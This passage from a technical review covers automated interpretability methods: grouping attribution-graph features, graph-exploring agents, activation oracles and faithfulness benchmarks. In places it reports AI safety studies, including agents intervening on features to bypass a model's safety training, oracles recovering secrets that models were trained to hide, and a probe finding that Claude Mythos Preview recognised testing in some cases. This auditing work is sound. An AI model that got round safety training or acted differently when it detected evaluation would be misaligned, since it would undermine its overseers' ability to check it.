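In the Dallas graph, for example, one feature peaks on "is" with an activation of 3.6. On a probe containing "the capital city", it reaches 62.9 on "the", just before "capital". The program searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that such a feature points to, and names this one "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

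The full Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the program put 458 of them into eight supernodes. The grouped features had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had annotated the same prompt using 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic version accounts for more of the computation, but a reader would have to trust the labels of over 400 more features.

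Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping one entity for another. To replace Indiana with Minnesota, for example, they suppressed features labelled with Indiana, its capital or its city, and amplified those labelled with the Minnesota equivalents. A swap succeeded if the model's output then contained the first piece of the new capital's name. For each pair of states, they tried seven combinations of the three kinds of feature, adjusted the strength of the changes if all seven failed, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. The table also shows how often the best single combination worked at the standard strength. One control used random features, and the other used the most influential features regardless of label.

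| Question | Pairs | Any attempt | Best single combination | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

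For the first three types of question, the labelled features did far better than the controls even without the extra attempts, which is good evidence that the labels capture something the model uses. For paintings, most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers couldn't choose a combination for each pair. They suggest that first names such as "Claude" are a poor target because they have so many other associations.

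Failed swaps can reveal errors in a label that a plausible description would hide. When the researchers tried to replace Windows with the headset maker Oculus using only the "company" features, the model wrote about the product, the Rift, and didn't name the founder. The features labelled as companies seem to represent products. Amplifying the features for Kansas led the model to name the city of Hutchinson instead of the capital, Topeka.

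The comparison with a human annotation covers a single graph. The researchers replaced each of the other 49 states with Texas, using either the automatic groups for Texas or the human ones. The automatic groups produced "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. However, the researchers amplified an average of only 4 features at a time with the human groups, compared with 96.5 with the automatic groups. A few well-chosen features worked nearly as well as a large group, so most of the features in the automatic groups may be unnecessary for explaining the answer.

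The rules are easy to inspect but don't transfer easily. They depend on a list of 87 English function words, so the groups for a French prompt made no sense until the researchers added French words. The researchers set the thresholds by trial and error on a few early examples. Moving each of the main thresholds by 10 percent changed the role of no more than 1.5 percent of features, but they didn't test how such changes affect the swaps. They have tried the method only on short factual questions with one unstated step. An earlier summary, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives the number of interventions as 45,596, while the full paper gives 44,596.

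### Comparing the three pipelines

| | *ADAG* | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Units | Neurons | Transcoder features, also neurons | Cross-layer transcoder features |
| Basis for groups | Causes and effects on a set of prompts | Written descriptions | Activations on test prompts |
| Prompts needed | 50 to 10,000 similar ones | One | One, plus 4 or 5 automatic probes |
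| Main human choices | Prompts, number of clusters | Degree of pruning, instructions | Thresholds, list of function words |
| Not used for grouping | Behaviour on other texts | Layer, position, edges | Edges, behaviour on other texts |

All three methods are automatic in that nobody has to read the features, but people still make choices that affect the result. In *ADAG*, the researchers chose 64 clusters for the capital questions, 20 for the harmful advice and 256 for addition. Too few clusters would merge "Dallas" and "Texas", removing the graph's middle step, while too many would spread one step over several clusters. Nobody would know the right number in advance for a new conversation. GPT-5 mini sets the number of groups itself, but the result depends on detailed instructions about which distinctions matter. Birardi and Paulo's rules produce one group for each different name.

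The pipelines also treat unclear features differently. *ADAG* puts every neuron into a cluster, even neurons that fit poorly. GPT-5 mini can leave features out, which keeps the diagram readable but might remove a step it classifies as irrelevant. Birardi and Paulo's program leaves out features that match none of its rules or respond inconsistently to the probes.

None of the three pipelines groups features by their direct connections to one another, although human analysts use these connections. *ADAG* comes closest because its profiles include effects that pass through other neurons, but they record only where an effect starts and ends, so two clusters with similar profiles could belong to different steps of the same chain. Anything missing from the original graphs, including an explanation of attention, is also missing from the pipelines' results.

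For tracing a conversation, Patel and colleagues' pipeline is the easiest to use because it needs only the prompt. *ADAG* would need many variations of the user's message, which a person or a model would have to write. In probe prompting, a language model can write the test prompts for a short factual question, but this may be harder for a question in the tenth turn of a conversation, which can depend on everything before it. Probe prompting also takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one modest graphics processor, including the time to compute the graph. At that rate, analysing every token of a 300-token reply would take 70 to 120 hours.

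It isn't clear which pipeline produces the best groups, because the researchers used different models, units and scores. They shared only one task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, and they already knew which steps to look for in it. Birardi and Paulo's swap test works with any grouping method, so researchers could use it to compare all three pipelines on the same graphs.

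## Answering questions about a model's internal processing automatically

Labelling every group in the Dallas graph doesn't show a user whether the model worked out the state or had memorised the sentence. Someone has to follow the edges from "Austin" back through "Texas" to "Dallas", compare that route with the shortcut, and describe the result. For a whole reply, they also have to decide which of several hundred graphs to open.

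Researchers have automated parts of this work by building agents that explore a single graph to answer a question, and programs that search many graphs for the few worth examining closely. Other tools translate the model's activations directly into words without using a graph.

### Agents that explore a graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), a paper for two workshops at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes AI agents that work together to answer plain-language questions about a model. One such question is whether a prediction depends on spurious features, which are clues that often accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it.

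The agents use tools to move through an attribution graph from node to node. They can choose each step based on what they have already found, much as a human analyst does.

The agents are ordinary language models without extra training. For each type of question, they receive a "skill", a set of written instructions and tools. One of these tools changes the activation of a transcoder feature, so an agent can test a hypothesis on the model being studied. To add a new type of question, someone has to write a new skill.

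Tan and colleagues tried the system on three tasks. The first was to find spurious features behind the output of a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something like toxic text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which also traces probes through attribution graphs, shows how a probe could go wrong. One feature detects the grammar of multiple-choice questions that compare several options. It could be mistaken for a reasoning feature because it appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that require reasoning and in none of the graphs for prompts that only require memory. A probe that relied on it would partly be recognising the format of the question. Features for a neutral, factual style counted against toxicity and in favour of truthfulness, so a truthfulness probe might classify a calmly worded falsehood as true.

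A small set of features accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. The list of features explained less about a probe that detects whether a film review is positive, probably because the answer can depend on a metaphor or a negation that affects the whole sentence.

The second task was to find a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never write. In the third, the agents tried to use interventions to get around a model's safety training. Tan and colleagues report results on all three tasks that are comparable to or better than those of specialised methods that don't use the graph. Where the results are only comparable, the advantage is not having to develop a separate method. Where they are better, the improvement could come from the graph or from the agents' ability to run many steps and experiments. Running the same agents with the same tools but without the graph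 would distinguish these explanations.

An agent is also limited to what the graph contains, so it can't find a cause such as a refusal feature that never became active.

### From an explanation to a correction

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez's January 2026 research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes a system that would answer a user's question about a model's internals and then change the model. Its eight research questions start with how to turn the user's query into a hypothesis about those internals and end with how to change the model and check the result. The agenda has no results yet.

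Barez's main example is a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks it, "Why do you think that?" The explanation might be that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. But the doctor may know that the patient belongs to a smaller group in which another cause is far more likely. An agent would then find the features responsible, try several ways of changing the model, estimate the side effects of each and make the best change permanent.

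No single method suits every correction, so the agent has to choose among several. For example, it might use transcoders to locate an error and then either adjust a few features or edit the weights.

Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps experts notice the model's mistakes and decide faster. This test is more demanding than the scores for labels and groups, because a coherent label can still be useless to a doctor. An explanation would fail if it convinced the doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis.

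Another example in the agenda shows how risky permanent corrections could be. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system reports that features for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis and suggests adjusting the features accordingly. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, and long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lung, which does. The explanation is valuable because it reveals that the model didn't factor in the flight, but the proposed correction would make the model worse.

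### Searching a thousand graphs

An auditor who doesn't yet have a question could use a program to look for graphs worth asking about. Patel and colleagues did this by having GPT-5.4 pick ten of their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs. One of the two interesting finds was the "North Fork" graph.

The other was for the passage "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the small Gemma 2 continued with "Animated". The most likely next words were all part of award category names, and the graph had a separate group for each category, including one for documentaries. The probabilities alone would have shown that several categories were likely, but the graph also suggests that the model develops them in parallel, each through its own features.

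Two out of ten is a usable rate for research, since reading ten graphs takes far less time than reading 1,000. But nobody read the other 990, so nobody knows how many interesting graphs the program missed, or whether ten picked at random would have been any worse. The number of misses is the most important figure for an audit.

### Predicting errors from graphs

Sometimes a user only wants to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong. A classifier might be able to predict this from numerical properties of the graph, without anyone labelling the features.

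*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries this on systems that fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question. These systems often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. From each set, they took 500 answers that another language model had judged correct and 500 it had judged incorrect.

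The attribution graphs were first built from transcoder features, and then all the features at each token position were combined into one node. The resulting graphs show how much one token influenced another, but not which concepts were involved. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections, and influence spread over more tokens than graphs of wrong answers, where a few tokens tended to dominate. Correct answers also made more use of the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, where the model usually combines information from different tokens.

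For each set of questions, the researchers trained a classifier on half of the graphs and tested it on the other half. On average, the classifiers were 11.53 percent more accurate than the same Llama model judging its own answers with "yes" or "no". This comparison favours the classifiers, because they were trained on 500 answers marked right or wrong and the Llama model was not. Path length and density may also depend on how long the texts are, so the classifiers could partly be measuring text length. Each classifier was tested only on the kind of question it was trained on, so it is unclear whether it would work on others.

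In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues mixed relevant and irrelevant passages for 667 questions. When the model answered correctly, more influence passed between the words of the question in the first eight layers, whereas when it answered wrongly, more went straight from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. The researchers then changed the attention patterns, strengthening attention within the question and weakening attention to the documents in the early layers, and strengthening the question's influence on the model's output in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, about 34 more correct answers. This supports the idea that the model was making too little use of the question, though the graphs can't show why, because they hold attention patterns fixed.

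Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did test whether such a classifier works on new tasks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted to detect wrong steps in the reasoning that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model writes before its answer. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders and computed a graph for each step. They then pruned each graph and calculated properties such as the number of active features, their average strength and influence, their distribution over the layers, and the density of connections. Finally, they trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the step was correct.

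The table shows the results on logic problems with "true" and "false", arithmetic problems and GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. Each figure is the percent chance that a randomly picked wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly picked correct one. Guessing would give 50. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Tested on | Best other method | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on word problems | Trained on all three |
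|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| Word problems | 62.6 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The classifier beat all the other methods on the task it was trained on, but mostly did worse than the best of them on a new task. In two of the six transfers, it did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of its performance, but this helps only if the training covers every kind of error that might occur. Nobody could guarantee that coverage for a chatbot, because its users can ask about anything.

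Even with the good scores, the classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it would also have to flag 37 percent of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80 percent in word problems. In the logic problems, where only about 2 in 1,000 steps are wrong, it would flag about 790 of the 998 correct ones.

The connections in the graph also contributed less than one might expect. The arithmetic score fell from 92.5 to 90.9 when Zhao and colleagues left out the measures of how nodes are connected, and to 88.3 when they left out the strength and influence of the features.

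In one case, the researchers detected an error and then looked for its cause. The model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. A feature associated with multiplication was unusually active in the last layer. When the researchers switched it off, the model wrote that 14 + 7 is 21 and went on to the correct result, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. But a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so switching this one off may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show why the model got the order wrong.

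All these classifiers need a graph for every answer or reasoning step, so they save an analyst's time without reducing the computation. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally demanding for routine use.

### Translating activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, without needing an attribution graph. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for three open models and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user runs the model under study on a text, copies its residual stream at a chosen layer for one or more tokens, and asks the oracle a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

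The question to the oracle contains a placeholder for each copied activation. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation to the residual stream at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own residual stream, v is the copied activation, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. Scaling v by ‖h‖/‖v‖ gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations of very different sizes.

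The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the other model received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it classifies texts. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the copied activations, which requires no human labels because the text already contains the answers. On most tests, the oracle performed best when trained on all three kinds of example.

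Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100 chip, compared with an estimated 210 hours to train a cross-layer transcoder for a model a quarter of that size. An oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on the newer H200.

Three of the four main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models played Taboo, giving hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Another model followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified these in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. In the third test, the oracle had to identify the gender a model assumed its user had. For the fourth, Karvonen and colleagues trained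 their own models on harmful advice. The oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, and had to identify the kind of advice.

On three of the four tests, the oracle matched or beat all other methods, including those that use only the model's text. These tests are hard because the answers aren't written out in the prompt and the oracle wasn't trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training. But it named the Taboo word only 21 percent of the time, so an auditor who doesn't know the word can't tell from a single confident answer whether that answer is correct.

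An oracle's answer also gives readers no evidence to inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) address this in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by reducing the model's activations to a short list of concepts before any question is answered. Their encoder reads the activations from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, for each token, keeps only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder, a language model, receives only these concepts and a question. Since the encoder doesn't receive the question, the list can't be tailored to a particular answer. Users can read an automatically written description of each concept on the list.

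The system first trains on web text, where the encoder reads activations from 16 tokens and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 from the concepts. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what the Llama model assumes about its users, such as whether they are married. The researchers trained it on 78 such attributes and held out gender and age for the main test. After enough training on web text, the system did about as well on these two as LatentQA, the method that activation oracles are based on, even though LatentQA can read the whole residual stream. On some more complex tasks, using only a few concepts reduced performance.

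The concepts can suggest reasons that don't appear in the model's responses. When the Llama model refuses a harmful request, its response usually mentions the user's safety. The decoder's answer instead mentioned legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang and colleagues call this use of the system speculative.

Readers also have to interpret the lists. In one example, the Llama model assumed that a user asking about hormones was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder apparently learned that these concepts represent men in general, but a reader has to guess this.

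Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, takes in activations and returns concepts rather than answers to questions. The concepts are those the model is, in the researchers' words, "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens uses an activation's effect on what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. If it returned "Texas" for an activation in the Dallas prompt, that would mean such activations tend to make the model more likely to mention Texas at some point, even if the next word is "Austin".

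The researchers tested whether these concepts work like a "global workspace". Some neuroscientists use this term for the brain activity available for speech and deliberate thought, as opposed to automatic processes such as adjusting one's posture, an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The concepts met all five of the researchers' criteria, including that the model can report them and reason with them. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which the researchers intervened on the concept of Spanish. This disrupted the model's ability to report the language and reason flexibly about it, but not its automatic processing of Spanish.

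That result shows that the lens finds something the model uses. It also shows a limit of the lens, because the automatic processing continued through a route the intervention didn't touch. If the researchers' account is right, most of a model's processing is automatic, and the lens isn't designed to reveal it.

### What the model represents and what causes its answer

Reading activations directly makes the most sense for long conversations. The model computes the activations anyway when it writes a reply, so a program can save them and read any of them later. This avoids the backward passes and huge tables of edges that make graphs of long texts take so much computation and memory.

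The linear probe, the simplest tool of this kind, has proved useful. It measures how closely an activation points in a direction that researchers have associated with a concept. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used one to check whether Claude Mythos Preview recognised when it was being tested, and the probe indicated that it did in 8 to 17 percent of cases. The blog also reports that feature-based methods have generally failed to beat simpler ones at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

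An oracle can report a concept that is present in the model but didn't contribute to the answer. Suppose a model has memorised the sentence about Dallas but also activates "Texas", because the word "Dallas" always triggers it. An oracle could correctly report that the model represents Texas, and a user would wrongly conclude that the model had reasoned in two steps. The oracle is also a language model, so it might even read only "Dallas" from the activations and infer "Texas" itself. Neuronpedia notes more generally that representations alone can't explain how a model does something, and that researchers also have to describe the computations built on them.

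The same objection applies to predictive concept decoders, which produce a list of concepts. Barez argues that the list loses the relations between concepts, such as one activating another, which then combines with a third to produce the answer. Barez also points out that activation oracles and concept decoders read from a model but don't change it, though Barez sees them as possible components of a larger system. For instance, a concept decoder could suggest which concepts to examine before other tools test how they interact.

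An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a secret may not need to know how the secret affects each word. But to find out whether a user's hint led to a wrong calculation, the auditor needs to know how the two are connected. The Jacobian lens measures an effect averaged over many contexts, whereas an edge in an attribution graph describes an effect within one prompt.

A conversation map could combine these methods by using an oracle or lens to read the activations at every token, and computing graphs only where something unexpected turns up, such as a concept that the reply never mentions. This would make the map practical to compute, but its contents would depend on what the oracle or lens detects. When Claude adds 36 and 59, for example, the oracle or lens might output the number 95 and miss the lookup features for "6 + 9", and that output would give no one a reason to compute the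 graph.

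## Testing whether an automatic explanation is true

A program that traces, labels and groups the Dallas graph might conclude that the model reached "Austin" by way of "Texas". Whether this is true depends on four separate questions:

- Does the replacement model behave like the original? If the transcoder gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" by a route of its own, the graph describes the transcoder and not the model.
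- Does the pruned graph keep what matters? The program may have removed another route to "Austin".
- Are the labels right? The "Texas" features might stand for southern states in general.
- Is the final story right? The model might activate "Texas" and still answer from a memorised sentence.

The transcoder's accuracy, the labels and the overall explanation need separate tests, because a transcoder could imitate the model perfectly and still have misleading labels, and an explanation built from accurate labels could still be wrong.

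*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Texas example to explain why matching outputs are weak evidence. If two mechanisms always produce the same output, testing outputs can't tell them apart, so the readable parts of a transcoder may correspond to nothing in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, writing that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function and go badly wrong on unusual text.

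### Constrained patching, step by step

Changing a feature inside the original model is complicated with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because each feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. The program runs the original model on the prompt and records all MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. The researcher picks a feature, a range of layers, and a number M by which to multiply the feature's activation.
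3. For each layer in the range, the program calculates a new MLP output.
4. It puts these outputs in place and runs the model from the last layer of the range to the end, with the attention patterns still at their recorded values.
5. The researcher compares the later features and the logits with those of the normal run.

The new output in step 3 is:

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

Here y(ℓ) is the recorded output of layer ℓ, a is the feature's normal activation, and d(ℓ) is its decoder for that layer. Setting M = 0 turns the feature off. The Dallas experiments use M = −2, which subtracts three times the feature's normal contribution.

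Constrained patching calculates all the new outputs in advance and holds them fixed, to avoid counting the same effect twice. Adding the change at each layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it could cause this double counting. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity at layer 2 causes part of the activity at layer 3. A change at layer 2 would then alter layer 3 before the program added the change meant for layer 3. Over many layers, the excess could become large.

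However, the fixed outputs also block real effects within the range. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the score of "Austin". When the researcher suppresses A, B drops almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C and the score of "Austin" also drop. They can drop only if the range ends early enough for the change to reach them.

The acronym prompt shows how much the range matters. According to the graph, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through groups at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13. They expected it to shrink if the range extended further, because the program would then hold the later groups at their normal values.

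A variant called iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range after each change, so it includes the knock-on effects. However, errors build up each time the program converts the model's activity into features and back, which makes it a less precise test of a particular edge.

### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often such tests succeed by switching off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recording how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared each change with the switched-off feature's influence on that later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

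This is good evidence that analysts can use graphs to choose which features to test. It doesn't show that graphs give the size or direction of an effect, because the correlation uses only ranks and influence ignores signs. Some of the agreement is probably automatic, since the researchers intervened over three layers, starting at the feature's own, and the direct effects within that range have to match.

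Another test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change in both models at one token position, for example by altering a feature in an early layer, and then measured how the activity at each later layer differed from normal. One layer later, the differences in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two changes u and v have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, then:

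‖u − v‖² / ‖v‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

This suggests that one layer after the intervention, the replacement model's reaction is about the right size but points partly in the wrong direction.

The mismatch between how the replacement model and the original model respond to a change grows with each layer. The predicted direction gets gradually less accurate, but the predicted size can be wrong by an amount Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect this happens because the replacement model keeps its normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model rescales its residual stream after a change. Single-layer transcoders had similar problems, so switching to them doesn't solve this. This is discouraging for mapping a conversation, because the most useful explanations connect an early word to an answer many layers later.

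The researchers point out that their case studies mostly worked despite these figures. One reason could be that the case studies required much less of the graph.

### Why the usual check is coarse

The case studies make it easier for a wrong explanation to pass by changing a whole supernode at once and reporting only the layer range with the largest effect.

If only one of the six features in a group affects the output, the test still succeeds and the other five stay in the explanation. In the acronym graph, for instance, the group for saying a word that starts with D has six features. The group for having A as the second letter has only one, and reversing its activation hardly changed the output. The researchers saw a clear effect only when they set it to minus five times its normal value. At that strength, the model may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so the result is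 weaker evidence of what the feature normally does.

Testing several ranges and picking the best one makes a false positive more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group has no real role, but each range has a 5 percent chance of producing a convincing effect anyway. If someone tries 17 independent ranges, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 percent. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. A program that checks thousands of groups automatically should therefore fix the range and strength in advance, or choose them on one set of prompts and test on another.

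### What the rest of the model contributes

Researchers can also check a pruned graph or circuit by disabling everything outside it. Arora and colleagues used this test to calculate a faithfulness score for neurons, where 1 means that the model still behaves normally.

A faithfulness score applies only to the circuit that researchers tested, which may not be the one in the diagram. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that in one leading study of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, the researchers interpreted smaller circuits than those in their main evaluation, and these smaller circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

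*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, designed to make these comparisons fair. Its four tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school-level science questions. Its main models range from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Anyone can submit a method, and the final scores come from a private test set.

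A method can score well at one circuit size and poorly at another, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. It summarizes the resulting curve with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve, and a higher value means the circuits perform the task better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and a lower value means the circuits behave more like the model, including its mistakes, which makes CMD better suited to testing explanations.

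For the last column of the table, the researchers trained a small model to perform the names task with a circuit they had chosen, so the correct circuit is known. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from that circuit above a random one from outside it.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small (CMD) | Arithmetic, Llama (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama (CMD) | Planted circuit |
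|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, stepping between inputs | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate, stepping between activations | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Exact test of each connection | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The gradient methods, which estimate each connection's effect without testing it separately, did best overall. They were nearly perfect on the simple tasks but clearly worse on the harder science questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot.

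On the planted circuit, even the best method ranked a false connection above a true one 19 percent of the time. The exact test, which had the best score on GPT-2 small, did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because the test is slow, so they ran it on too few examples, and because removing one connection at a time can't show what several do together. The scores come from different models, so they don't prove that faithfulness is misleading, but they do show why researchers need some cases with a known answer. The circuits in this benchmark consist of attention heads and MLP layers, so attribution graphs, which are made of features, still need a comparable test.

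### Faithful circuits for a single prompt

Most circuit research averages over many similar prompts, but a user wants an explanation of one reply. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for circuits behind a single answer. They analyze the original model rather than a substitute built with transcoders, which might behave differently. But their nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are hard to label.

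They first had to replace the faithfulness score, because it breaks down on single prompts. The score divides by the difference between the model's performance on the original question and on a version with the key information removed. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 without the information, and the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness of over 2, although the circuit clearly doesn't match the model. Wu and Barez use this instead:

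NDF = 1 − min( |m(model) − m(circuit)| / |m(model) − m(model without key information)|, 1 )

The score is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the model and 0 if the gap between them is at least as large as the difference the key information makes. In the example, the gap is 0.14 and the difference is 0.12, so the score is 0.

Importance estimates from one prompt are also noisy, so they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They built a circuit from each of the ten versions, tested every circuit on the original question, and kept the best. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, circuits with 1.3 percent of the connections in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached an average NDF of 0.6. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7 percent of the connections to reach that level.

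The comparison shows that some small circuits reproduce much of an answer, and that the standard method often misses them. The 0.6 is probably somewhat too high, though, because Wu and Barez used the same score on the same question both to choose the best of ten circuits and to report the result. A circuit that gave the right output by chance would also be chosen. As a check, they examined the circuits for one randomly chosen names prompt, each with 500 connections. All of them shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core, but most of each circuit depended on the wording.

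### Why label scores can mislead

Neither kind of test shows whether the labels are right. Automatic labels usually come with their own score, but a wrong description can still score well.

A description can pass the detection test by naming something that accompanies the cause of a feature's activation, rather than the cause itself. For example, the wrong label "the sum ends in 5" fit the snippets for the 6 + 9 feature.

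This may partly explain why human experts scored below both automatic methods in the audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne. One feature helps predict that the next word will be about applications. The human description of this role scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5 percent. The researchers estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are mainly about the next token, and that the automatic methods described all of these wrongly.

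Careful wording also lowered scores. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This scored 59 percent, while Delphi's shorter "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. The language model that does the scoring seems to have trouble applying a description with several conditions. On a third test, which compares descriptions and texts numerically, the experts scored 85.9 percent and the automatic methods 87.5 percent. Nearly all of the experts' deficit therefore came from the tests in which a language model has to apply the description.

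Some of the human descriptions may have been worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them better by criteria they had set themselves, using only 27 features. But the example about applications doesn't depend on that judgement, because a description of the preceding text can't explain what a feature does to the output.

The best defence of scores is that they can still be related to something useful. Wu and Barez tested this on sentences where GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender. For 32 sentences, they switched off the gender-related features in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. The bias fell by an average of 0.81 on the logit scale with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. The difference is clear, although even with the best circuits, the bias measured in probability fell by only 0.063 from an initial 0.542. The result supports scores for circuits, which measure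 effects on the model, but not necessarily scores for labels.

Interventions support some automatic labels more directly. Birardi and Paulo swapped one state for another, and the swaps worked far better with labelled features than with random ones. In *ADAG*, the program labelled one cluster as suppressing southern capitals. When the researchers switched it off, the probability of "Austin" rose slightly, from 96.5 to 98.4 percent, as the label implies. A label based only on the texts that activate the cluster could easily have missed the suppression.

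The connections in a graph seem to contain useful information too. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied transcoders and attribution graphs to image-generating models and tried to correct the colour a model tends to give an object. Features chosen through the graph corrected the colour more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they were active together. On one model, the features chosen through the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

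### Whether the story fits

Researchers can use a pair of prompts to test an explanation that describes steps, such as "the model adds the last digits and carries the one". In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues run a model on 17 + 25, where the last digits produce a carry, and replace the activity that supposedly represents the carry with the activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the explanation is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

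For addition, the best method produced the expected answer in at most 65 percent of cases on Llama and 44 percent on the small Gemma 2, even at the most favourable layer. When the researchers tested which answer the model had selected in easy science questions, the best results were 99 to 100 percent. The low figures for addition could mean that the methods failed to find the carry, or that these models don't carry the one, which would fit the parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. A failed test doesn't identify which part of the explanation is wrong.

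Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own activations in these tests, and they did worse on the science questions. A unit with a clear label is therefore not always a good place to intervene.

### Whether a second analysis gives the same result

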